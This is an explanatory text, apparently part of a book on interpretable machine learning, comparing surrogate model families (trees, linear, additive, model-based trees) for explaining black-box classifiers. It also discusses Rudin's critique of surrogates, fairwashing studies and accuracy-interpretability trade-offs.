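The theorems are most useful where a program has to supply the explanations. A bank that has to give thousands of rejected applicants a correct reason needs to know whether its software can find one in time. The results for families of trees and linear models guarantee that it can, which no experiment could do. If the bank's model comes from a hard family, the bank can still try the software on that model and see how long it takes.

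## Which family should a surrogate come from, and how large may it be?

Someone who can't explain a black box directly can train a surrogate to imitate it and explain the surrogate instead. The surrogate's family matters because a function that takes one line in one family can take a tree with hundreds of thousands of leaves in another. Size matters too, because a surrogate that is too large to read doesn't help anyone understand the black box.

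### Global surrogates and TREPAN

A global surrogate imitates the black box on all the kinds of input it normally receives. As the first section described, we train one by running the black box on a set of inputs and fitting a simple model to its outputs. These inputs can be the black box's training data, other recorded cases or invented ones, but we should measure fidelity on inputs that we didn't use to train the surrogate.

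In ordinary training, correct answers are often scarce. A bank, for example, has to wait years to see who repays a loan. A surrogate is trained on the black box's answers instead, and the black box can label as many invented inputs as anyone wants.

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presents TREPAN, an early algorithm that builds a decision tree to imitate a neural network. An ordinary tree algorithm has less data for choosing each test as the tree grows. If it starts with 1,000 cases, about 60 are left on each branch after four levels of tests. TREPAN generates new cases that satisfy all the tests so far and uses the network to label them, so it always has at least 1,000 cases for choosing the next test.

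TREPAN decides where to add a test by multiplying the share of cases that reach each leaf by the share of those cases that the tree gets wrong. A leaf that receives 40 per cent of cases and has 90 per cent fidelity scores 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. A leaf that receives 10 per cent and has 50 per cent fidelity scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first. In the experiments, it stopped at 15 tests, the number in a full tree of depth 4.

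A single TREPAN test can have several conditions, in the form "at least m of these n conditions hold". The table compares TREPAN's trees with those of C4.5, a standard algorithm that Craven and Shavlik trained directly on the data. Each C4.5 test has one condition. The tree sizes are averages over several runs.

| Task | TREPAN's fidelity | Tests in TREPAN's tree | Conditions in TREPAN's tree | Tests in C4.5's tree |
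|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 11.8 | 20.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters (a DNA task) | 85.7% | 9.2 | 23.8 | 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 10.0 | 36.0 | 155.0 |
| Congressional votes | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 |

TREPAN's trees are smaller than C4.5's on all four tasks if we count tests, but larger on three if we count conditions. Craven and Shavlik argue that their trees are as comprehensible as C4.5's, though they admit that comprehensibility is hard to measure, and they didn't test the trees on readers.

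When TREPAN invents cases, it chooses each feature's value separately, subject only to the conditions on the path, so it can produce combinations that never occur, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The tree may then use some of its few tests to imitate the network on people who don't exist. The fidelity figures come from real test cases, so they don't hide this problem.

### LIME and its objective

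A tree with 15 tests can't follow a complicated network everywhere. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, therefore asked for less. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), trains a surrogate that only has to match the black box near one input, x. Out of a family G, it looks for the model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

The symbols have the following meanings:

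- f is the black box. For a classifier, f(z) is the probability that it gives to a particular class for the input z.
- πₓ(z) is the weight of z, which is larger the closer z is to x. The formula is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between x and z, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. An input at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 2σ has a weight of 0.02.
- L is the loss, which measures how badly g imitates f near x. It adds up πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² over a sample of inputs. Here z′ is a description of z in terms that a person can understand, such as a list of which words a text contains.
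- Ω(g) is the complexity of g. For a tree it can be the depth, and for a linear model the number of non-zero weights.

Ribeiro and colleagues call the models in G only "potentially interpretable", because some of them may be too complicated to read. Their objective therefore treats the family and the individual model separately. The choice of G gives the surrogate a familiar form, and Ω has to keep it small enough for a person to read.

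Adding the loss to the complexity requires deciding how much an extra word must reduce the error to justify including it. LIME avoids this decision in practice by setting Ω to zero for models with at most K words and to infinity for all others, so the task is to find the most faithful linear model with no more than K words. In one image example, K is 10 and the features are patches of the picture instead of words. Finding the best K features exactly takes too long, so LIME chooses them with the lasso and then fits their weights. The paper uses the same K for every explanation but suggests that K could be as large as the user can handle.

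A short list of words can expose a flaw in a classifier. One of the paper's classifiers separates online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it correctly labels 94 per cent of the posts held back for testing. LIME's explanation of one prediction shows that the classifier relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appears in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those are about atheism.

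The choice of G and of the terms in z′ also restricts what LIME can explain. If a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", an explanation that works by removing patches of the picture cannot express that. If the black box is strongly non-linear even close to x, there may be no faithful linear surrogate. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring faithfulness for several families and choosing the best one for each case, but leave this for future work.

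### A function that suits linear models

The cost of choosing the wrong family is easiest to see with functions simple enough to work out by hand. Consider a black box with 21 yes-or-no features that outputs 1 if at least 11 of them are 1. Assume that all possible inputs are equally likely. A linear surrogate with equal weights is exact:

output 1 if x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₁ ≥ 11

The smallest exact tree has 705,432 leaves, as an earlier section reported. A path can end only once it has found 11 ones or 11 zeros, because until then the remaining features can still decide the majority either way. A path that ends with the eleventh one has already found ten ones and j zeros, in any order, where j is anything from 0 to 10. There are C(10 + j, j) such paths for each j, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Summing over j gives C(21, 11) = 352,716. Equally many paths end with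 the eleventh zero, so the tree has 2 × 352,716 = 705,432 leaves.

A tree that people can read has to stop much earlier. After three tests, 18 features are still unknown, and the number of ones among them behaves like the number of heads in 18 coin flips.

| Ones found in three tests | Probability | Best prediction | When it is right | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 1 | At least 8 ones among the other 18 | 75.97% |
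| 2 | 3/8 | 1 | At least 9 | 59.27% |
| 1 | 3/8 | 0 | At most 9 | 59.27% |
| 0 | 1/8 | 0 | At most 10 | 75.97% |

The average is ¼ × 75.97 + ¾ × 59.27, or about 63.4 per cent. Because all the features play the same role, no tree of depth 3 can reach a higher fidelity. A surrogate that always gave the same answer would reach 50 per cent. The same calculation for depth 10, which allows up to 1,024 leaves, gives only 73.5 per cent.

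However, a linear surrogate with at most ten non-zero weights can't do better than 73.5 per cent either, since it also uses only ten of the features. The exact linear rule has 21 non-zero weights, so it exceeds the limit, although "at least 11 of the 21" is easy to remember. Counting non-zero weights gives 21 equal weights the same size as 21 different ones, even though the equal weights are easier to read. TREPAN could express the whole function as a single test with 21 conditions. A sensible size limit for this black box would therefore be based on something other than the number of features.

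### A function that suits trees

Suppose a bank judges self-employed applicants by their savings and everyone else by their income. Let x₁ be 1 for self-employed applicants, x₂ for those with large savings and x₃ for those with a high income. The bank's rule is "if x₁ then x₂, else x₃". A tree that tests x₁ first and then either x₂ or x₃ represents this rule exactly with four leaves.

The best linear rules agree with the bank on seven of the eight possible inputs. One such rule accepts if 2x₂ + x₁ + x₃ is at least 3.

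| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Bank | Linear score | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (wrong) |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

No linear rule can get all eight right, for the same reason that no additive model could check the form with two boxes in an earlier section. Under any linear rule, the scores of the accepted applicants (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) add up to the same total as the scores of the rejected applicants (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), so no cutoff can separate the two pairs.

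This surrogate misrepresents the effect of self-employment, despite its fidelity of 87.5 per cent. Its positive weight on x₁ means that being self-employed always counts in an applicant's favour. In the model it approximates, self-employment helps applicants who have savings but no high income, hurts those who have a high income but no savings, and makes no difference for everyone else.

Another linear rule, which accepts if 2x₃ + x₂ − x₁ is at least 2, also agrees with the bank on seven inputs, but it always counts self-employment against the applicant. Four linear rules that make different decisions agree with the bank on seven of the eight inputs. Two of them give x₁ a positive weight and two a negative one, so we can't use fidelity to decide which to believe.

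A local surrogate can do better. Suppose we fit a linear model to the bank's outputs with LIME's loss. If the loss weights all eight inputs equally, each feature's coefficient is the average output when that feature is 1 minus the average output when it is 0. We can focus the fit on one applicant by dividing an input's weight in the loss by nine for every feature on which it differs from hers.

| Inputs that count | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Weight on x₃ |
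|---|---|---|---|
| All eight equally | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mostly those near (1, 1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Mostly those near (1, 0, 1) | −0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The global fit suggests that self-employment is irrelevant, although it determines which of the other two features the bank looks at. Each local fit is right about its own applicant. Self-employment got the applicant with savings accepted and the one without savings rejected. But someone who saw only one local fit would draw the wrong conclusion about the other applicant, while the four-leaf tree explains both decisions.

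### Additive surrogates

When features are numbers instead of yes-or-no answers, an additive model can imitate curves that a linear model misses. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (2018), Tan, Caruana and colleagues trained additive surrogates for neural networks, producing a curve for each feature. "Distillation" means training a simple model on a complicated one's outputs. Methods that explain single predictions usually give one number per feature, such as "age added 0.2 to this patient's risk". A curve can also show that age makes no difference until 60 and then matters more every year. Tan and colleagues report that the curves describe how the networks behave, based on quantitative tests and inspection.

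An additive surrogate can be much smaller than a tree, as the linear rule was for the majority vote. Suppose a black box divides each of five features into three bands, gives every band its own score and adds up the five scores. An additive surrogate needs 15 numbers to reproduce this. A tree may need a leaf for every combination of bands, or 3⁵ = 243 leaves.

Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues (2023) write in *DeforestVis* that rule sets become very long and trees very deep when they imitate complex models accurately, and that surrogate trees for image-recognition networks can have hundreds of levels. They also cite a study of an earlier tool in which people almost never looked at more than two conditions of a rule at once. Their tool therefore uses stumps, which are trees with a single test.

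The AdaBoost algorithm trains the stumps one after another and gives more weight in training to the cases that earlier stumps got wrong. Each stump's vote then has a weight of log((1 − e)/e), where e is the stump's share of errors. The weight is about 2.2 when e is 10 per cent and zero when e is 50 per cent. Users of the tool can add stumps and see how fidelity changes.

Since each stump tests only one feature, the weighted sum is an additive model. All the stumps that test income combine into one stepped chart. Forty stumps on four features therefore amount to four charts, so counting stumps overstates how much a reader has to take in. Twenty-one equally weighted stumps would reproduce the majority vote exactly. But no number of stumps can reproduce the bank's rule for self-employed applicants, because no additive model can.

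### Trees with a linear model in each leaf

A model-based tree combines two families by dividing the inputs into regions with a few tests and fitting a separate linear or additive model in each. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compares four algorithms for building such trees: SLIM, GUIDE, MOB and CTree. It measures fidelity with R², which is 1 if the surrogate matches every output and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average.

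In one experiment, the data came from the formula x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃ plus a little noise, with each feature between −1 and 1. The product x₂x₃ is a smooth interaction, since the effect of x₂ changes gradually with x₃, and a tree has to approximate it with steps. If we ignore the noise and split x₃ into equal intervals, we can calculate the fidelity of a tree with linear models in its leaves.

| Leaves | R² |
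|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 |
| 2 | 0.963 |
| 4 | 0.991 |
| 8 | 0.998 |
| 16 | 0.9994 |

Each doubling of the number of leaves cuts the error to a quarter. The measured results agree with this. When the black box was a linear model that already included the product, SLIM reached 0.963 with about two leaves and 0.9993 with about 16. When the black box was made of boosted trees, SLIM reached 0.963 with about two leaves and 0.991 with about 14. In that second case, the last dozen leaves add less than three percentage points, and a reader may be better off without them. An additive model with a single two-feature map for x₂ and x₃ would capture the whole formula, and Herbinger and colleagues recommend considering such models when the interactions are smooth.

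In another experiment, the effect of x₂ depends on a yes-or-no feature, x₃, and on whether x₁ is above its average. This creates four groups, in which raising x₂ by one unit changes the output by 16, 8, 0 or −8. A single linear surrogate would give x₂ a coefficient of about 4, which is wrong for all four groups. SLIM and GUIDE found the groups and, with the settings the researchers chose for comparison, always produced trees with four leaves. MOB and CTree usually split the data on x₂ itself instead of on x₁ and x₃, which determine its effect. As a result, they needed many more leaves and still had lower fidelity.

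Even within one family, the training algorithm can determine whether the surrogate is small. The tests were easy, with at most four features and black boxes whose form already suited the formula. Herbinger and colleagues say that interpretability declines very quickly as the number of regions grows.

### Linear models, trees and mixtures near a single case

Lahiri and Edakunni (2020), in *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees*, compared three kinds of local surrogate for a black-box random forest: LIME's linear model, LORE's decision tree, and their own tree with linear models in its leaves. To compare the families fairly, they trained all three on the same synthetic inputs, which LIME generated around each of 25 test cases.

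| Dataset | Linear model | Decision tree | Tree with linear models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 89% | 90% | 98% |
| Breast cancer | 93% | 98% | 98% |
| Banknotes | 88% | 99% | 99% |
| Pima diabetes | 90% | 97% | 97% |

The mixed surrogate also did better than the linear one on three tasks with numerical outputs. Its typical error, as a fraction of the spread in the forest's outputs, was 0.56, 0.33 and 0.40, compared with 0.83, 0.46 and 0.58 for the linear surrogate.

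But the researchers didn't match the surrogates for size. Their tree could have a depth of 4 and therefore up to 16 leaves. With 13 features, the linear models in those leaves could contain 224 numbers, compared with 14 in a single linear model. The researchers also measured fidelity on the training inputs, which favours the more flexible model. Still, someone interested in one prediction from the mixed surrogate has to read only a path of up to four tests and one linear model.

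Another test shows how much fidelity depends on the inputs. Lahiri and Edakunni normally train their surrogate on cases generated by a neural network, which learns to imitate the 20 recorded cases most similar to the one being explained. On classification tasks, the surrogate's fidelity was 98 or 99 per cent on these inputs but only 62 to 81 per cent on LIME's, which spread more widely. On one numerical task, its error rose from 0.55 to 14.29 with LIME's inputs. LIME's linear surrogates did better on the other method's inputs, with fidelity of 72 to 97 per cent. The researchers take this as evidence that their inputs represent the neighbourhood better. It could also mean that a flexible surrogate trained on a narrow group of cases fails outside that group, and both explanations could be true.

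They also compared rules that define where an explanation applies. Coverage is the share of cases that meet a rule's conditions, and precision is the share of those for which the explanation gives the black box's output. On Adult, a public census dataset, rules from a method called Anchors had 97 per cent precision but covered only 7.5 per cent of cases. The paths of the mixed surrogate covered 64 per cent with 80 per cent precision. On the COMPAS data, LORE's rules covered 48 per cent of cases with only 13 per cent precision, so they usually did not match the black box's output for other people who met the same conditions.

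### How wide should the region be?

*Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard et al., 2021) treats coverage, fidelity and complexity as quantities that users have to balance. If a linear surrogate with five features isn't faithful enough, users can allow more features or shrink the region it covers, but they learn almost nothing about the model from even a perfect surrogate for a tiny region. If two surrogates are equally faithful and simple, the one that covers more is preferable because its explanation applies to more cases.

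They demonstrated this with a neural network that separates two interlocking crescents of points. They drew circles of different sizes around one point, sampled inputs from each circle and trained a logistic regression on the network's predictions. The surrogates were generally less faithful in larger circles, and the weight on one of the two features was negative in small circles but positive in large ones. So whether that feature counted for or against a class depended on the chosen radius, which a reader of the explanation might never be told.

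Poyiadzi and colleagues therefore recommend looking at a range of sizes. If the weights stay about the same over a wide range, the explanation doesn't depend much on the exact radius. If a weight changes sign, the reader at least learns at what radius. The approach works well with two features, which can be plotted. With 50 features, it is much harder to sample a neighbourhood thoroughly or to decide what its shape should be.

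### Stability when the surrogate is trained again

Surrogates trained on different samples of inputs can differ even if their fidelity hardly changes. For each circle, Poyiadzi and colleagues trained 500 surrogates, each on a fresh sample of 200 points, and plotted how much the weights varied. Anyone building a surrogate can run the same test, since new answers from the black box are usually easy to get.

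Guidotti and Ruggieri (2018), in *Assessing the Stability of Interpretable Models*, compared the stability of different families. They trained linear models, rule sets and trees on ten public datasets, 50 times each, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time, and recorded which features each model used. Linear models were the most consistent and trees the least. The order was roughly reversed for accuracy.

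This comparison favors linear models because ridge regression, one of the linear methods in the study, normally gives every feature at least a small weight, so the set of features it uses hardly ever changes. Guidotti and Ruggieri also compared how the linear models ranked their features by importance, which is more informative, but that measure doesn't apply to trees. In addition, they trained the models on the original data, not on a black box's outputs. A tree surrogate might be more stable if its training algorithm, like TREPAN, can get the black box's outputs for thousands of extra cases before choosing each test.

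Herbinger and colleagues tested surrogates and found none that was best overall. They checked whether two trees with the same number of leaves grouped the same cases together. With smooth interactions, small trees from MOB and CTree matched each other more often than those from SLIM and GUIDE. With interactions that switch on and off, the trees from SLIM and GUIDE always had four leaves, while the others varied a lot in size between runs.

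One reason for instability is that many different models can perform almost equally well. Vidal and Ferry describe how such models can rely on different features, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. More data helps if the differences come from small samples, but not with the bank's rule, because linear rules that favour self-employment and those that penalise it fit equally well even when we know the bank's answer to every possible input. Averaging their weights would hide the disagreement. It is better to report that linear surrogates can't show how self-employment counts, or to use a tree.

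### No common measure of size

Counts of leaves or weights help compare the complexity of models only within one family, as an earlier section explained. Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Any ML Model?*, point out that model complexity has no universal definition, which makes it difficult to choose between types of surrogate. One candidate is the number of steps needed to compute a prediction. By this measure, the two exact surrogates for the majority vote are about equal. The linear rule adds up 21 numbers, and the tree counts as only 11 to 21 tests, because the measure includes the path to one leaf and ignores the other 705,431 leaves.

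A comparison of fidelity between families therefore depends on how researchers match their sizes. A linear model with ten weights may beat a tree with eight leaves but lose to one with 16. Researchers can address this by reporting fidelity for a range of sizes in each family. They can also measure size by how well people can follow a model, for example by finding the largest tree and the largest linear model whose outputs people can predict within a minute. None of the surrogate comparisons above measured size this way.

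### A procedure for choosing

None of the comparisons supports always using the same family, but together they suggest an order in which to make the decisions.

The first step in choosing a surrogate is to identify the reader's question. Renftle and colleagues list seven questions someone might ask about a spam filter, and argue that current explanation methods answer only the question of how the filter tells spam from other mail. A surrogate can't show whether the filter is right, or which decisions during its development made it behave as it does.

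**2. Pick a family whose form answers the question.**

| Question | Suitable family |
|---|---|
| How much does each feature add? | Linear models, or additive models if effects may be curved |
| Which facts settled this case? | Small trees, after removing unnecessary conditions from the path |
| Does one feature change the effect of another? | Small trees, possibly with linear models in the leaves, or additive models with a few two-feature maps |

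The features must also be meaningful to the reader. If a surrogate for an image classifier takes single pixels as inputs, it will either have low fidelity or, as Renftle and colleagues argue, be almost as complex as the classifier.

**3. Modelers should set a size limit before training.** Otherwise they may be tempted to keep adding leaves until the fidelity looks good. The limit should be based on what readers can manage, ideally tested in a short trial with some of them, and it should count whatever makes that family hard to read.

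**4. Measuring fidelity on the inputs that matter.** The inputs that matter are usually recent real cases that the surrogate hasn't seen. If a surrogate agrees with a bank's model on 97 per cent of 900 employed applicants but only half of 100 self-employed ones, its overall fidelity is 92.3 per cent, even though it does no better than a coin flip on the smaller group. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a review of models that adapt to their context, describes the same danger for any single model of a mixed population. The largest group can dominate the fit, or the model can describe an average that fits nobody. It therefore makes sense to report fidelity separately for each group, with enough cases in each. If the true fidelity is 90 per cent, an estimate from 50 cases can easily be off by 8 percentage points, and one from 500 cases by 2 or 3.

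**5. The surrogate should be retrained on new samples.** If its main features, the signs of its weights or its first few tests change, the reader shouldn't rely on them, however high the fidelity. For a local surrogate, this step should include neighbourhoods of different sizes.

**6. Changing the family or narrowing the region can fix a surrogate that fails.** Raising the size limit is also possible, but only if readers can still follow the result. For the bank that treats self-employed applicants differently, a linear surrogate fails because the sign of its self-employment coefficient is arbitrary. A tree with four leaves solves the problem. Narrowing the region to self-employed applicants also works, because the rule for them is "accept if savings are large". That surrogate has only one condition and is always right when applied only to self-employed applicants.

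Some black boxes have no readable surrogate that is faithful over a useful region. The size limit should still stay the same, because a larger surrogate would match the black box more closely but would also be too complex to follow.

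## When is a small model trained directly better than a surrogate?

A small model can learn from the original data instead of imitating a black box. If it makes the decisions itself, nobody needs a surrogate. Rudin argues that people should prefer such a model whenever a decision has serious consequences. Whether she is right depends on how badly surrogates can mislead and how much less accurate a small model is than a black box.

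### Rudin's argument

Rudin's case against surrogates has three steps:

- If a surrogate matched the black box on every input, it could replace the black box.
- If it doesn't match everywhere, it is wrong about the black box for some inputs.
- People who can't tell whether an explanation is correct can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

The first step assumes that people can read the surrogate. A decision tree that exactly matches the majority vote of 21 features has 705,432 leaves, which is too many to read, so replacing the black box with it would not help. But the step holds when the exact match is small. If a bank finds that its random forest is equivalent to a tree with eight leaves, it should use the tree.

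The second step is true by definition. In Rudin's example, a surrogate agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time, so a tenth of its explanations are wrong. This example doesn't fully support the third step, because a bank can run both models on every applicant and see where they disagree. If 1,000 people apply, the bank knows which 100 can't get an explanation from the surrogate. That is bad for those 100, but it doesn't make the other 900 explanations wrong.

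The 900 may also be wrong because two models can give the same answer while using different features, a reason Rudin considers more important.

### Same predictions, different features

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove in *How do I fool you?* that a surrogate can mislead even when its fidelity is perfect. Their proof uses two features, x₁ and x₂, that have the same value for everyone in the population. The black box predicts 1 if x₂ is at least 0, and the surrogate predicts 1 if x₁ is at least 0, so the two models agree about every real person. If the law forbids using x₂ but allows x₁, the surrogate makes an unlawful model look lawful.

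Only an invented case can reveal the substitution. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1, the surrogate predicts 1 and the black box predicts 0. "Every input" in Rudin's first step must therefore include inputs that never occur. Real features rarely match perfectly, but some are close enough that a model can use one in place of another, such as zip code in place of race.

A surrogate can also make a model look worse than it is. ProPublica, an American news organisation, fitted a linear model to the reoffending scores from COMPAS. Because the linear model used race, ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may not use race at all. Since race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, a linear surrogate could use race to approximate non-linear effects that it can't represent.

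Lakkaraju and Bastani tested how much the choice of features affects people's trust in a model. They used records of about 32,000 defendants whom American courts had released on bail, and asked 47 law students which features a model should and shouldn't use. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but ignored jail time and failures to appear. Its rules were readable, so they could show it to some participants and treat it as a black box for the rest. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one of three surrogates, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

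| What participants saw | Fidelity | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | Used | Not used | 9.1% |
| First surrogate | 98.9% | Used | Used | 10% |
| Second surrogate | 97.3% | Not used | Not used | 70% |
| Third surrogate | 98.2% | Not used | Used | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so the exact percentages mean little, but the difference between the top two rows and the bottom two is very large. The researchers had told all the participants that the explanations showed only correlations, but this didn't help.

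Six other students could ask for different surrogates of the same model, for example one that showed how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six students trusted the model. This suggests that people are harder to mislead if they can choose what to ask, although six people are too few to be sure.

### Fairwashing

A company that wants to hide a biased model can train many surrogates and show the one that looks best. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, use this word for creating the false impression that a model respects an ethical value. To show how easy it is, they wrote LaundryML, a program that searches for rule lists with a low value of

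(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Disagreement is 1 − fidelity. Unfairness is the difference in how often two groups, such as men and women, get the favourable prediction. A higher β puts more weight on looking fair, and a higher λ makes the lists shorter.

The researchers applied LaundryML to random forests trained on two public datasets. They picked the rule list with the highest fidelity among those with at most half the forest's unfairness.

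| Dataset | Forest's unfairness | Rule list's unfairness | Rule list's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income, by gender) | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% |
| ProPublica (reoffending, by race) | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% |

An auditor who insisted on 90 per cent fidelity would accept the first rule list but reject the second, which disagrees with the forest on a quarter of cases. LaundryML was even more successful with single decisions. For each of the 2,634 women in the income data who received the unfavourable prediction, it found a rule list that gave the same prediction and had no gender gap among similar people.

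A surrogate with high fidelity can still greatly understate the gap between groups in a model's acceptance rates. Suppose a bank's model accepts 300 of 1,000 men and 170 of 1,000 women, a gap of 13 percentage points. A surrogate makes the same decisions, except that it rejects 36 of the accepted men and accepts 36 of the rejected women. It therefore accepts 26.4 per cent of men and 20.6 per cent of women, a gap of only 5.8 points, yet it agrees with the model on 1,928 of the 2,000 applicants, or 96.4 per cent. Reporting fidelity by group wouldn't reveal the problem, because fidelity is 96.4 per cent for both men and women.

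With the same number of disagreements, another surrogate could show a gap of 20.2 points. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) proposes using this kind of range to measure the risk. If high-fidelity surrogates can show anything from a small gap to a large one, no single surrogate is good evidence about fairness.

An auditor who can query the bank's model can skip the surrogate and simply count how many men and women the model accepts. Fairwashing is a danger mainly when the auditor has to rely on the company's own explanation.

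In the 2019 experiments, the rule lists had slightly lower fidelity for people outside the group whose complaints they were meant to answer. Auditors might have been able to use that difference to detect the rule lists. But the 2021 paper shows that such surrogates can also justify later unfair decisions, and that a surrogate made for one black box can work for another. Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that fairwashing will be difficult to detect in practice.

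### Surrogates as idealisations

The philosopher Will Fleisher defends surrogates in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) by comparing them to the idealised models that scientists use. Physicists, for example, often treat gas molecules as if they took up no space and didn't attract each other. These false assumptions make little difference at ordinary pressures, and the model helps people understand why a gas heats up or expands. On this view, a surrogate can also provide understanding even if it is wrong in places.

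This is a good answer to the third step of Rudin's argument, because it shows that an explanation can be inaccurate and still useful. But physicists know that the simple gas model fails at high pressure and what it leaves out. Someone who presents a surrogate should likewise state which inputs they measured its fidelity on, which features it omits, and whether changing one of those features alone would change the black box's output.

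Whether a surrogate can safely leave something out also depends on the question. A rule list that omits race might be a reasonable idealisation for someone who wants to know roughly how a bail model treats people with long criminal records. It is useless for someone investigating discrimination, even if its fidelity is 98 per cent.

Rudin proposes calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. A summary can be useful without describing how the black box works, and few people would expect it to give the reason for one defendant's score.

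### Why an accurate small model might exist

Direct training is an attractive alternative only if some small model is accurate enough. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, offer a reason to expect one. For a given family and dataset, they define the Rashomon set as all models f for which

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

Here L is the error on the training data, f* is the model in the family with the lowest error, and θ is a small tolerance. If the best model is wrong on 10 per cent of cases and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong on at most 11 per cent. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the family in this set.

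If the set is large, a simple model may well be in it. Semenova and colleagues illustrate this with a family of 100,000 models and a simpler family drawn from it at random. The table shows how many models the simpler family needs to have at least a 99 per cent chance that its best model does about as well as the best of all 100,000.

| Share of the 100,000 models that are nearly as good as the best | Models needed in the simpler family |
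|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5,156 |
| 1% | 526 |
| 5% | 104 |

In the middle row, each random draw has a 99 per cent chance of missing the good models. The chance that 526 draws all miss is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5 per cent.

Simple models are not a random sample of complicated ones, and the researchers call the example artificial. Their more realistic version requires that every complicated model has a simple one close to it and that a small change in a model changes its error only slightly.

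The first of these conditions can fail. No linear model can check the form with two boxes from an earlier section, but infinitely many neural networks can, since we can rescale a hidden unit without changing the output. Those networks all make the same predictions, so having many of them doesn't make it more likely that a linear model will work. Rudin therefore states the argument for sets of models with diverse predictions, and Semenova and colleagues define a second ratio that counts models with the same predictions only once.

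Nobody can observe the set that matters most, the models that will do well on future cases, so Semenova and colleagues suggest an indirect test. If several standard algorithms perform about equally well on a dataset, the Rashomon set may be large, and it is worth searching for a simple model. Training a few standard models usually takes much less work than finding the best small one. But the test should include very different algorithms. Random forests, boosted trees and neural networks can all learn the rule for the two boxes, so equal scores among them wouldn't show that a linear model could learn it too.

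The researchers also trained trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree on 52 public datasets. Each time, the error fell and then levelled off, while the Rashomon ratio began to shrink. The turning point was often a good place to stop adding complexity. This supports the idea that extra complexity eventually stops helping, but a model at the turning point could still be too large for anyone to read.

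### What direct training costs in accuracy

Many publications include a diagram in which accuracy falls smoothly as interpretability rises. Leblanc and Germain (2024), in *Interpretability in Machine Learning*, reproduce eight such diagrams and question whether the relationship is so simple. Rudin criticises a well-known one from DARPA, the US defence research agency. The diagram's axes have no units, and it is not based on data.

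*Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2023) distinguishes between a trade-off in theory, for example on artificial data, and one that people face in real projects. The trade-off clearly exists in theory, since a tree with seven leaves can't represent the majority vote of 21 features. How often it matters in practice depends on how often real data resemble that vote.

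Rudin thinks this is rare for structured data, which means tables whose columns have a clear meaning. On data from Florida, the three-rule list from the first section has about the same error rates as COMPAS. In her work predicting failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset, and reading the models and then correcting the data brought larger improvements. In a 2018 competition on credit data, which asked entrants to build a black box and explain it, an interpretable model did just as well. She writes that she has never found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. But she and her colleagues worked on most of these problems themselves, and a broad benchmark is a better test.

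*The non-linear nature of the cost of comprehensibility*, a 2022 study in the *Journal of Big Data*, covers 90 tabular datasets with two classes each. The white boxes were decision trees, rule sets and logistic regressions with at most seven leaves, rules or coefficients. The black boxes were random forests, neural networks, support vector machines and larger versions of the white-box types, with more than 50 parts. The researchers also trained surrogates on the predictions of the best black box, with the same limit of seven.

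The best black box beat the best white box on 62 of the 90 datasets, or 69 per cent. On the other 28, a white box with at most seven parts did at least as well. The study measures the gap relative to the better model, so if a black box is right 90 per cent of the time and a white box 87 per cent, the gap is 3 ÷ 90, or 3.3 per cent. The gap was small on most datasets, but the black box was far ahead on a few and the white box was far ahead on a few others. The average gap would therefore be a poor guide to any particular project.

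The gap tended to be larger when a straight boundary could not separate the classes, and smaller when the data contained more noise or irrelevant features. This fits the Rashomon argument, since noise makes it harder for any model to perform much better than the others.

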